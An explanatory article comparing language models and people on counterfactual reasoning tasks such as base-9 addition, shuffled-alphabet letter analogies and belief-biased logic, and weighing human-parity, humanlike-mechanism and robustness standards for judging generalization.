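# Human parity or humanlike mechanism: what standard should a model's generalization be judged by?

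## What does it mean to judge a model's generalization against people?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text will continue. This training also enables it to answer questions, do sums and write code. Generalization is the ability to do these things correctly in cases that differ from the ones in the training text. It matters because nobody can list in advance all the cases a model will meet, and because a high score on familiar problems has more than one possible explanation. The model may have learned a method that works for every problem of that kind, or it may have memorized many answers and picked up habits that work only when a question has its usual form.

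Researchers try to separate these explanations by altering a familiar problem and checking whether the model's accuracy holds. It often falls, and some conclude that the model cannot reason abstractly. Others reply that people also do worse on problems in an unfamiliar form, and that nobody takes this as proof that people cannot reason. Researchers also disagree about whether to compare models and people by how many answers they get right or by how they reach them. Some would not compare models with people at all.

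### One sum in two bases

The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the column to its right. The right-hand column gives 7 + 2, which is nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column gives 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so the solver again writes 0 and carries 1. Converting to base 10 confirms the answer, since 27 in base 9 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and 25 + 56 = 81, which is 100 in base 9.

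The base-10 sum is a *default item*, a problem in its usual form, and the training text probably contains many examples like it. The base-9 sum is a *counterfactual item*, the same kind of problem under an unusual rule. Both can be solved by adding in columns, and only the value at which you carry changes, so a solver with a general method should do about equally well on both. A solver that had only stored the answers for all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers would score 100% in base 10 but have no method for base 9. The *drop* is the accuracy on default items minus the accuracy on the matching counterfactual items.

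In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into an experiment that later work often revisits. They tested four models from early 2023: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude v1.3 from Anthropic and PaLM-2 from Google. Each model got 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases (8, 9, 10, 11 and 16), with a prompt that stated the base and listed its digits. For bases other than 10, the researchers kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. A sum like 21 + 34 is 55 in both base 9 and base 10, so it would not show which base the model had used.

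A model might answer a base-9 question wrongly only because it missed the instruction to use base 9. The researchers therefore added a *comprehension check*, a simple question that tests whether the solver has understood the unusual rule. Here the check asked for the next number after a given one. The number after 28 is 29 in base 10 but 30 in base 9. Of the 200 check questions in each base, half used numbers ending in the base's highest digit, which require a carry, and half used numbers ending in 0, which don't.

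These are the results when the prompt also told the model to think step by step (accuracy in percent, drop in percentage points):

| Model | Base 10 | Base 9 | Drop | Base-9 comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 59.6 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.0 | 9.8 | 89.2 | 77.0 |
| Claude v1.3 | 98.7 | 0.9 | 97.8 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 0.6 | 81.6 | 53.5 |

The check-question scores in the last column change how to read the other columns. The check questions on numbers ending in 0 have the same answer in both bases, so a model that ignored the instruction and counted in base 10 would score 50%. It would also get every sum wrong, because of how the researchers chose the sums. Claude and PaLM-2 scored about 50% on the check questions and got nearly every sum wrong. Their large drops are therefore weak evidence about adding in base 9, because it is not clear that they were adding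 in base 9 at all. GPT-4's result is more informative, because it answered nine in ten check questions correctly and still got most of the sums wrong.

GPT-4's drop also varied a lot with the set-up. Its accuracy was higher in bases 8 and 16 (60.2% and 74.0%) than in base 9, and Wu and colleagues think this is because those bases appear more often in text. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 reached 88.4% in base 9 against 99.9% in base 10, which shrinks the drop from about 60 points to 11.5. These results make it hard to conclude either that GPT-4 simply could not add in base 9 or that it had a general method it could readily use.

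Addition was one of 11 tasks. Others included predicting the output of programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, judging whether chess openings are legal when knights and bishops have swapped starting squares, and drawing logical conclusions from premises that contradict common sense. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 73.5% on the ordinary version to 24.8% on the altered one for the programs, from 87.8% to 53.6% for the chess openings (where guessing gives 50%), and from 98.8% to 82.7% for the logic. There were exceptions, such as PaLM-2 placing objects in a room slightly better when north and south were swapped, possibly because a lot of plotting software flips its vertical axis in the same way.

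Across most tasks, though, the models did better than chance under the unusual rule but clearly worse than under the usual one. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some transferable skill but also relied on procedures specific to the familiar form. They explicitly refused to treat the two words in their title as mutually exclusive. They also found that models and items with higher default scores tended to have higher counterfactual scores, which is a reason to keep ordinary tests.

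### Newer models on similar items

The four models are long out of date, and results on later models are patchy. In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reused the number-base arithmetic with GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.7, 80.9 and 65.4 on the final answers. Those figures do not belong in the table above because they are F1 scores, which count both missed and spurious answers, and because the researchers supplied the correct intermediate results. The researchers also gave no base-10 score, so the drop cannot be calculated.

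Some tests show no drop. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every number puzzle in a set whatever the base, though a perfect score mostly shows that the puzzles were easy for them. Small models still drop sharply. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that when problems came with contrary-to-fact rules, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and one with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

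Models make mistakes even in the familiar base when the numbers get long. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits and writing only the answer. Most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits, though the version of Gemini that could run code was the exception. Errors in carrying or aligning columns accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes. Few people could add two 20-digit numbers in their heads either, so the comparison with people starts to matter here.

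### Scores, abilities and procedures

Wu and colleagues tested only models on the base-9 sums. They hypothesized that people might do worse on a fixed time budget, but not necessarily with ample time to reason and revise. Testing that takes a *matched human baseline*, meaning the scores of people on the same items as the model, under conditions as similar as possible. It is hard to decide what counts as similar, including whether people get pencil and paper and whether they see the rule once or 16 worked sums first. GPT-4 gained about 50 points from the worked sums, so a comparison in which only the people or only the model saw them would be nearly worthless.

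The hypothesis rests on a distinction from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of it, where fatigue, distraction and limited memory get in the way. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines in a 2020 PNAS article. In tests of models, performance is a solver's score and competence is the general ability that the testers want to measure.

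Performance and competence can differ in either direction. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the examples of a student who cheats and scores well without knowing the material, and one who knows it but fails because of nerves. To avoid crediting a machine with "knowledge", they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. They argue, with some justification, that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, asking whether a model that scores well really understands but seldom asking what else might explain a bad score. A model can easily fail for other reasons, because a test may make *auxiliary demands*, things it requires besides the ability in question, such as counting positions in a list.

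Two equally competent solvers may still work differently. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. Suppose two solvers add 27 and 62 in base 9. One adds the columns and carries at nine. The other converts the numbers to 25 and 56, adds them in base 10 and converts 81 back to 100 in base 9. You can't tell the two apart from correct answers alone, but you might from their errors, the time they take or the working they write down. Pylyshyn wanted strong equivalence from a theory of the human mind, and that is plainly the right standard for such a theory. Whether a language model should meet it too is a separate question, and most of the present dispute is about that question.

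### Three standards

The *human-parity standard* judges a model by whether it does as well as people on the same items and whether its accuracy drops no more than theirs when the items change. The comparison is meant to show whether a failure is peculiar to the model or whether people would fail too. Both sides of the dispute over letter-string analogies (if ABC becomes ABD, what does IJK become?) have argued on these terms. Taylor Webb and colleagues claim that models match people, and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell answer that the match breaks down when the alphabet is out of order.

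Under the *humanlike-mechanism standard*, a model must not only score well but also err as people do, or solve the problem as people do, to be credited with abstraction. Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They had models solve puzzles made of coloured grids and state the rule in words, then judged whether the rule used the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. Their claim concerns *humanlike* abstraction, and they do not call a working rule wrong for being unexpected. Millière and Rathkopf oppose the wider version, in which any departure from the human method counts against a model's competence, and call it "mechanistic chauvinism". They judge competence by whether the procedure is general and flexible, so a general way of adding that no human uses would qualify.

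The *robustness standard* requires steady accuracy across variants that leave the underlying problem unchanged, regardless of how people perform. It addresses the engineering question of whether a model will still work when the wording or the rule changes. Wu and colleagues apply this standard. They wrote that human behaviour is "largely orthogonal" to what they ask of models, and that an ideal learner would form a concept of addition and apply it in any base. By this standard, people's mistakes in base 9 may be interesting, but they don't excuse a model's.

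### The same result under each standard

GPT-4 fails the robustness standard because its accuracy falls from 98.2% in base 10 to 38.6% in base 9, and no human testing is needed to show this. The only possible defence is that changing the base does not "leave the underlying problem unchanged". Wu and colleagues concede that base 9 may be slightly harder because its sums have more digits on average, but such a small difference seems unlikely to account for 60 points. With 16 worked examples the model still fails, though by much less.

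We can't yet judge GPT-4's 38.6% on base-9 sums by the human-parity standard, because we have no human score to compare it with. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people who had never used base 9 fell from nearly 100% in base 10 to 40% in base 9 when working in their heads with a minute for each sum. GPT-4 would then be about level with them, and its drop would show nothing special about language models. If they got 95% with paper and unlimited time, GPT-4 would be far below them. The verdict depends on how people actually score, and on which of the two conditions is the fair match for a model that writes out its steps.

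Under the humanlike-mechanism standard, a researcher would examine a model's wrong answers. For 27 + 62 in base 9, an answer of 89 means that the solver ignored the rule and added in base 10. An answer of 90 means that it carried correctly out of the first column but not the second, a slip that anyone new to base 9 might make. Two models could both score 38.6%, one making mostly the first error and the other mostly the second, and only the second would look like a person learning. The published accuracy table does not separate these errors, but Wu and colleagues released the models' full responses, so anyone could count them.

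A success can also meet some standards and leave others unsettled. A model that scores 98% in both bases meets the robustness standard, at least for number bases, and very likely human parity as well. If its working shows that it converts each sum to base 10 and back, Millière and Rathkopf would have no reason to withhold credit, because the method is perfectly general. But the score and the working wouldn't show whether the model has the schoolroom idea of carrying and would use it in a new setting where converting to base 10 doesn't help.

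## Do people also do worse on counterfactual items?

People do worse on some counterfactual items and about equally well on others, and there is now enough data to say roughly which. Adults and eight-year-olds solve simple letter puzzles about as accurately when experimenters shuffle the alphabet or replace the letters with symbols. On hard letter puzzles, an unfamiliar alphabet can make people much less accurate. People also do badly on some short logic problems whenever common sense suggests the wrong answer.

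Most of the data on alphabets come from letter-string analogies, which several teams have given to both people and models in ordinary and altered versions. The best-known experiments tested 2022 to 2024 versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the model scores are out of date. The human scores haven't become outdated in the same way, and there are no human scores for the base-9 additions.

### GPT-3 against 57 students

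The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string analogies in the 1980s as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies. A typical puzzle shows a b c d changing to a b c e and asks how i j k l should change. Most people answer i j k m, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". Someone could also answer i j k e, using the rule "replace the last letter with e". Both rules fit the example, so the "correct" answer in experiments with these puzzles is the one that the researchers, and usually most people, prefer.

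Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote a new set of such puzzles with six kinds of change, such as extending the sequence by a letter, removing a repeated letter or putting a scrambled sequence in order. They made some puzzles harder by making the second string less like the first. Its letters might come in pairs (i i j j k k l l), run backwards (l k j i), have x's between them, or skip every other letter of the alphabet (i k m o). They call each such difference a "generalization", a narrower sense of the word than usual. A puzzle could have up to three.

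GPT-3 did better on the puzzles than 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Its odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.76 times the students' odds, mostly because of the puzzles with no added generalization. Each added generalization made the puzzles harder for both, cutting GPT-3's odds roughly in half and the students' odds by about a third. So people did worse on some versions of the puzzle even with the alphabet in its usual order.

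GPT-3 also beat 40 students on digit matrices, grids of numbers with one cell missing. The students varied a lot, and the best got every answer right. In a replication, also called *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) gave the same materials to Mixtral-8x7B, which anyone can download, and confirmed the digit-matrix results.

### A shuffled alphabet and a longer step

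GPT-3's training data surely contained the alphabet many times, and it may have contained letter-string analogies too, since websites discuss them. Hodel and West's *Response* (2024, first circulated in 2023) therefore changed the easiest puzzles in two ways, lengthening the step from one letter to two and shuffling the alphabet. The solver sees the whole shuffled alphabet, which begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a. In one puzzle, x y l k changes to x y l b, because b comes two places after k, and the solver has to change t n j r in the same way. The answer is t n j a.

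With both changes, GPT-3 scored under 10% on four of the six kinds of puzzle. It did about as well as before only on removing a repeated letter and sorting, neither of which requires producing a letter that isn't already in the string.

Before testing any people, Hodel and West showed the GPT-3 results to Webb, who objected that people would also find the altered puzzles much harder. Hodel and West then tested 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington on 18 puzzles each: six in the original form, six with a step of two, and six with a step of two in the shuffled alphabet. The students scored about equally high on all three sets, so Webb's prediction was wrong for these puzzles.

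The GPT-3 side of the comparison has a weakness, though. Hodel and West ran a comprehension check with the shuffled alphabet and a step of one, and GPT-3 passed if it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy. It failed on one kind of puzzle. That threshold is low, and a model that barely meets it may well be confused about the alphabet.

A later experiment gave Webb's prediction more support. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) used Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet to test people recruited online. One group of 99 solved puzzles with a step of one, and a separate group of 97 solved puzzles with a step of two. People found the step of two harder, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (P = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹), though the P value doesn't measure its size. GPT-4 also did worse with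 the longer step, and worse than people overall, until Webb and colleagues let it write and run code.

The two human results are hard to reconcile, and neither study tested all four combinations of alphabet and step. Hodel and West did not test people on the shuffled alphabet with a step of one, and Webb and colleagues did not test them on the ordinary alphabet. If stepping by two is hard only in an unfamiliar alphabet, the Washington students should have done worse on their last six puzzles, but they didn't. Perhaps they were a stronger group than the online participants. They also worked for course credit, and their instructions included an extra example that introduced the shuffled alphabet. Whatever the reason, the human score a model has to match depends on which people the researchers recruit and what instructions they give them.

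### Lewis and Mitchell's larger test

In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) reported that people stayed accurate on altered letter strings while GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. Later that year they ran a much larger version of the study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which is the best single source on how people handle unfamiliar alphabets.

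Lewis and Mitchell recruited 263 native English speakers online and gave each of them 14 puzzles and two attention checks. They rejected the answers of the four people who failed the checks. Some puzzles used the ordinary alphabet. Others used a permuted alphabet in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had changed places, so that a u c d might change to a u c e in an alphabet where u and b had swapped. A third kind replaced the letters with an ordered list of 10 or 15 symbols. The solver could always see the alphabet or symbol list. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 attempted the same kinds of puzzle, with no instruction to reason step by step.

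The table gives the results (accuracy in percent, averaged over all the alphabets):

| Solver | No added generalization | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

Every column mixes ordinary and unfamiliar alphabets, so the differences along a row show the effect of difficulty. Adding a single generalization more than halved people's accuracy, from 75.4% to 35.8%, while GPT-4's fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. People led GPT-4 by 30 points on the easiest puzzles and by 6.5 points on the hardest. They stayed ahead of every model in every column, but the results on the harder puzzles alone would not suggest that people can do these puzzles and models can't.

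The effect of an unfamiliar alphabet is visible only among puzzles of the same difficulty. On puzzles with no added generalization, people's accuracy hardly changed between the ordinary alphabet, the permuted ones and the symbols. The models' accuracy fell as the alphabets became less familiar, and it fell most on the symbols. The models seem to have understood the set-up, since in comprehension checks GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% to 100% of the time.

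On puzzles with one added generalization, people's accuracy did drop substantially in the symbol alphabets. This is the clearest case in the letter-string work of people doing worse because of an unfamiliar alphabet, and it appears only when the puzzle is also harder. Working memory is a plausible cause, though Lewis and Mitchell did not test this. Looking up the next symbol in a printed list is easy, but it is harder when you also have to remember that the target string runs backwards or that every other symbol is a distraction.

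With three added generalizations, neither people's nor models' accuracy varied much across alphabets. Scores were only 8% to 26%, which left little room for a further fall, so the lack of a drop is almost no evidence of robustness to unfamiliar alphabets. Some answers marked wrong also follow a different rule that fits the example, which lowers both people's and models' scores on the harder puzzles.

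The averages in the table also come from different mixes of puzzles for people and models. In the first column, symbol puzzles make up 268 of the 1,876 human answers but only 40 of the 2,140 answers from each model. The models did worst on the symbols, so with equal mixes the 30-point gap between people and GPT-4 would probably be wider. In the second column, symbol puzzles make up more than a quarter of the human answers, about a sixth of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and none of those from GPT-3, which was no longer available by then. People's scores dropped on exactly those puzzles, so the table understates their lead there too.

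Lewis and Mitchell also repeated the original comparison in the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 scored about as well as it had in Webb and colleagues' study, but the new human participants did better than Webb's UCLA students on the easiest puzzles. In the main experiment, people beat all three models on those puzzles even with the alphabet in its usual order. GPT-3's lead over people in 2022 therefore depended partly on who the people were or how the researchers instructed them.

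### Moving the blank in a grid

A digit matrix has three rows of three cells. If the rows are 1 3 5, 2 4 6, and 3 5 followed by a blank, the missing number is 7, because each row goes up in twos. Lewis and Mitchell altered these puzzles in two ways. In one version, the blank could be anywhere in the grid instead of always at the bottom right. In the other, symbols replaced the digits. They gave each of 301 people ten matrices from a single version.

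People did no worse when the blank was moved. Their accuracy was 71.5% on the original matrices and 77.1% with the blank moved, though different people solved the two versions, so the small rise may reflect differences between the groups. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, and GPT-3.5's from 81.3% to 48.0%. Both models scored higher than people on the original version but about 30 points lower on the altered one. Confusion about the format might explain part of the fall for GPT-3.5, which correctly identified the blank's position in only six of nine trials, but GPT-4 got all nine right. The blank's position may matter more to models than to people because a continuation of the text naturally goes at the end.

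Replacing digits with symbols hardly changed overall scores for people or models. People scored 70.4%, GPT-4 79.2% and GPT-3.5 79.0%. People's scores did fall on the matrices that combined three rules. Similarly, in the letter strings, people coped with strange symbols until the puzzle was also hard.

GPT-4 handled symbols well in the grids but badly in the letter strings, probably because Lewis and Mitchell left out the grids with rising or falling numbers, since their symbols had no order. The remaining rules only require the solver to keep track of which symbols appear where. Hodel and West's two exceptions, removing a repeat and sorting, fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-3 and GPT-4 seem to have had much more trouble with an unfamiliar order than with unfamiliar characters.

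### Rewriting a story

People and GPT-4 both did worse on one of Lewis and Mitchell's tests that wasn't designed to be harder. The test used 18 story problems from earlier psychological research. In one of them, a mule finds some pears, suspects that they are rotten, wants to check, can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver must say which of two other stories is the better analogy. In the right one, a girl suspects that some records are bad, wants to buy them to find out, can't afford them and is disappointed. In the wrong one, the same girl can't afford the records and then decides that they were probably boring anyway. The events are similar, but cause and effect are reversed, because the girl's doubts result from failing to get the records instead of prompting her to try.

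Lewis and Mitchell noticed that the right story often copied the first story sentence by sentence, so a solver could pick it on style alone. They rewrote the right stories to remove this resemblance. People's accuracy fell from 78% to 70% (720 answers per version), and GPT-4's fell from 86% (31 of 36) to 72% (26 of 36). GPT-4's drop was larger, but it was only five answers, and Lewis and Mitchell rightly say that 18 stories are too few to tell whether the difference is real. The surface resemblance apparently helped both people and GPT-4 somewhat.

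Swapping the order of the answers affected GPT-4 but not people. People scored 78% whether the correct story came first or second. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 of 18 when it came second. The stories were the same in both orders, so their difficulty can't explain the gap.

### Children, adults and four later models

If adults stay accurate in a strange alphabet only because they have years of practice with puzzles and codes, children should find it harder. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) tested 42 children aged seven to nine at a Dutch primary school and 62 adults online. Everyone attempted five short letter-string analogies in the Latin alphabet, then the same five in Greek letters and again in a made-up list of symbols. Four models from 2024 attempted the same problems,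 in about 55 runs each.

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols | Drop, Latin to symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 | −1 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 | 46 |

The figures are percentages, and the drop is in percentage points. In the Latin alphabet, GPT-4o matched adults and Llama did better than children. In the symbol list, every model scored at least 19 points below children. Neither children's nor adults' scores dropped.

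By contrast, the children did much worse on harder items. They got 85% on the easiest item, where a b changes to a c and g h should become g i. They got 38% on the hardest, where c d changes to b d and m m n n should become l l n n, which requires stepping backwards and noticing the doubled letters. Adults fell from 97% to 81% on the same two items. So children who fail an item usually fail because of its rule, and would have failed with that rule in any alphabet.

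Two features of the design make comparisons with Lewis and Mitchell's results inexact. The five rules came in the same order in each alphabet, so a child who worked out item 3 with Latin letters could reuse the idea with Greek ones. That practice may explain why the children's scores rose slightly, and it may have hidden a small drop caused by the unfamiliar symbols. Stevenson and colleagues gave the models the same chance by including all the earlier questions and answers in the prompt. The puzzles were also short and mostly easy, and Lewis and Mitchell's participants had no trouble with symbols on puzzles like that either.

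The models had to answer in at most ten tokens (word fragments), which left no room for written reasoning. They might well have done better with more room. Results from 2024 on other puzzles are mixed. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, reports a test in which solvers had to use the meanings of words to complete meaningless strings. Claude 3 matched people on it, and two other models did worse.

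### Logic problems that people get wrong

People's performance holds up with strange alphabets, but not on all unusual problems. Suppose all students read, and some people who read also write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. Many people accept the argument anyway. If you replace "write essays" with "are professors", far fewer accept it, though the logic is the same. Psychologists call this *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In an experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

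The best-known case is the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people are asked which ones they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a card with a D and no 3 can break the rule. Most people pick D and 3, even though nothing on the back of the 3 could break it. When the same problem is about drinking age, with cards for beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Mathematical training helps, but even academic mathematicians have scored below 50% on the version with letters and numbers.

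Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave newly written items of both kinds to people and to five models of the period, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. They also included a simpler task, in which the solver says what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. Both people and models did well on it, and whether the right answer was believable made no significant difference. The puddle question is counterfactual by any definition, but people still did well on it, presumably because it takes a single step.

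On the syllogisms, both people and models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed, and both tended to call an argument valid if they agreed with its conclusion. On the Wason task, everyone had to choose exactly two of four cards, so guessing would be right one time in six. People did no better than chance overall, and a cash bonus for correct answers made no difference. The slowest 15% of people, who spent more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but stayed near it on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than people on this task, but the realistic wording also helped them more.

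These results make some of the model failures look less serious. Belief bias would lead us to expect people to show a fall like GPT-4's on Wu and colleagues' logic items. Lampinen and colleagues used different items and different models, so their results don't measure how people would do on Wu and colleagues' items, but it would be very surprising if people did equally well on both versions.

People cope with a shuffled alphabet but fail the four-card Wason task. One possible explanation is that people falter when a wrong answer comes to mind easily and nothing about it looks wrong. In the Wason task, the tempting wrong card is the 3, which appears in the rule. In a believable syllogism, the reader would have agreed with the conclusion anyway. The old order is also tempting in a shuffled alphabet, but the solver can look at the new list and quickly see that the old answer is wrong. Lampinen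 and colleagues did not test this idea, and people's drop in accuracy on hard symbol puzzles probably has a separate cause.

Adding in base 9 has something in common with both. The rule is simple and the solver can keep it in view, as with the alphabets. But people have decades of practice carrying at ten, so the base-10 answer, 27 + 62 = 89, looks right. Each sum also takes several steps, which is when people began to struggle with unfamiliar symbols. I expect people to do noticeably worse in base 9, and worse still without paper, though we can't estimate the size of either drop from the letter-string data.

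### Reasoning models since 2025

Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to future work. No published study appears to have compared such a model with people on the shuffled or symbol alphabets yet. The closest results use other kinds of unusual problems, and few include people.

These models do well on ordinary questions. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), their accuracy ranged from 83.1% to 90.5% on analogies and from 72.6% to 78.2% on deduction. Conflict with known facts still lowers their scores. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, on six sets of logic problems. The models averaged 72% when the content agreed with known facts and 58% when it contradicted them, although the instructions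 told them to reason only from the premises. Negation widened the gap, to more than 30 points on arguments of the form "A or B, not A, therefore B", while longer chains of reasoning did not. Asking the model first whether the conclusion was factually true halved the average gap, to 7 points. This looks a good deal like belief bias, but the human data for comparison have to come from studies like that of Lampinen and colleagues.

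Models' scores fell much further on puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) report that o3-mini fell from 86.6% to 17.0% on a harder set, and DeepSeek R1 from 80.6% to 23.2%. The harder set combines longer rules, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the solver is seeing. People's scores also fell steeply when Lewis and Mitchell made letter strings harder, so these results can't show a weakness specific to machines until people attempt the harder set too.

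*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) offers a small comparison using two kinds of sentence that people misread. Garden-path sentences lead the reader to a wrong interpretation at first ("the old man the boat"), and some comparisons sound fine but make no sense ("more people have been to Russia than I have"). DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of reasoning for the kinds of sentence on which people do worse, and its chains for the nonsensical comparisons were over 1,000 tokens longer than for matched ordinary sentences. But the model also rambled and looped on the ordinary sentences, so the length of its reasoning is at best a rough measure of difficulty.

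The most recent test that includes people uses computer code. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), people and small models had to work out what obfuscated programs do, meaning programs rewritten to be hard to read without changing what they do. The strongest reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was more accurate than the people, as was the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, though only marginally. Both models did far worse under a tight limit on output length.

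## When are people and models taking the same test?

A human score is useful for judging a model only if the people and the model faced the same difficulties. Giving both the same questions is a start, but a question can be hard for reasons unrelated to the ability the researchers want to measure. People get tired, forget the instructions and lose interest. A model doesn't, but it may fail to track which symbols share a column or run out of room to write its answer. In a matched comparison, these side difficulties affect both about equally.

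Many published comparisons fall well short of this. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) examined some well-known claims that machines had outperformed people. One image-recognition claim compared the model with a single person. For several language tests, researchers had not reported how many people took part, how they were recruited or how much their scores varied. A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found similar faults, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). Samples were small or consisted of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answered different questions, and researchers did not estimate uncertainty.

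Cowley and colleagues also ran their own comparison of people and an image classifier, on learning a new category of object from one example. People have seen many objects, which would give them an unfair advantage, so the researchers used computer-generated nonsense objects. People also forget pictures, so they could look at blurred copies of the earlier ones while they answered. On easy trials, the 134 participants recognized the new category about as well as categories they had seen five examples of (95.8% against 94.6%), while the classifier scored 54.4% on the new category and 92.7% on the others. On hard trials with the five-example categories, though, the classifier did better than people (79.6% against 71.9%). Cowley and colleagues admit that some people may have compared each object with the blurred pictures, despite instructions not to.

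### Instructions and practice

In the sentence "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", even though two other nouns and another verb come between them. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on nested sentences like this in 2022, and people did better on the hardest ones. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. In 2023 he repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompt. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

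Millière and Rathkopf, who discuss both experiments, take this as a warning about mismatched conditions, and it is a strong one because such a small change removed the human advantage. But examples won't necessarily close every gap. Lewis and Mitchell tried three prompts on their letter-string puzzles, one of which closely copied the instructions they gave people, including a practice puzzle with its solution. All three GPT models did best with a shorter prompt that had no practice puzzle, so Lewis and Mitchell used that one for the main results. If anything, this favoured the models, since people got only one set of instructions.

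Their choice also shows that giving people and models identical wording isn't always fairest. Instructions that help a person may distract a model, and a researcher who tries several prompts on the model but never revises the instructions for people has put more effort into helping the model. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot study to check that people understand the task, which is roughly the human equivalent of trying out prompts.

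### Time, tokens and tools

A minute of a person's time can't be converted into a number of model tokens. A model that has to reply with only the answer is somewhat like a person doing mental arithmetic against the clock, and theoretical work shows that models of the usual design can't solve many step-by-step problems this way. The same model can therefore get the same question right or wrong depending on how long it reasons. Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2025 experiment in which allowing more "thinking" tokens raised scores on hard mathematics and science questions. A low score under a tight token limit is weak evidence of how the model would do with a higher one.

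Lewis and Mitchell nevertheless had a good reason to ask for bare answers. They were checking the claim that GPT-3 solves new analogies without training or elaborate prompting, and a test of that claim should use the same simple conditions. Webb's team agreed that this case was of particular interest. But the result therefore applies only to models used in this way.

Matching budgets is easier when the work takes hours. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in designing machine-learning experiments, gave 24 specialists the same computing power and clock time as the models. Both groups used the same AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, to write their code. The specialists were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, because those were the skills being tested.

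*AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which models build AI agents for business tasks, has looser rules. Two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours, and they could use a coding assistant that ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agent they were competing against. Neither side was consistently ahead, but this comparison measures what a person adds to Opus 4.8 and provides very little evidence of how people would do without it.

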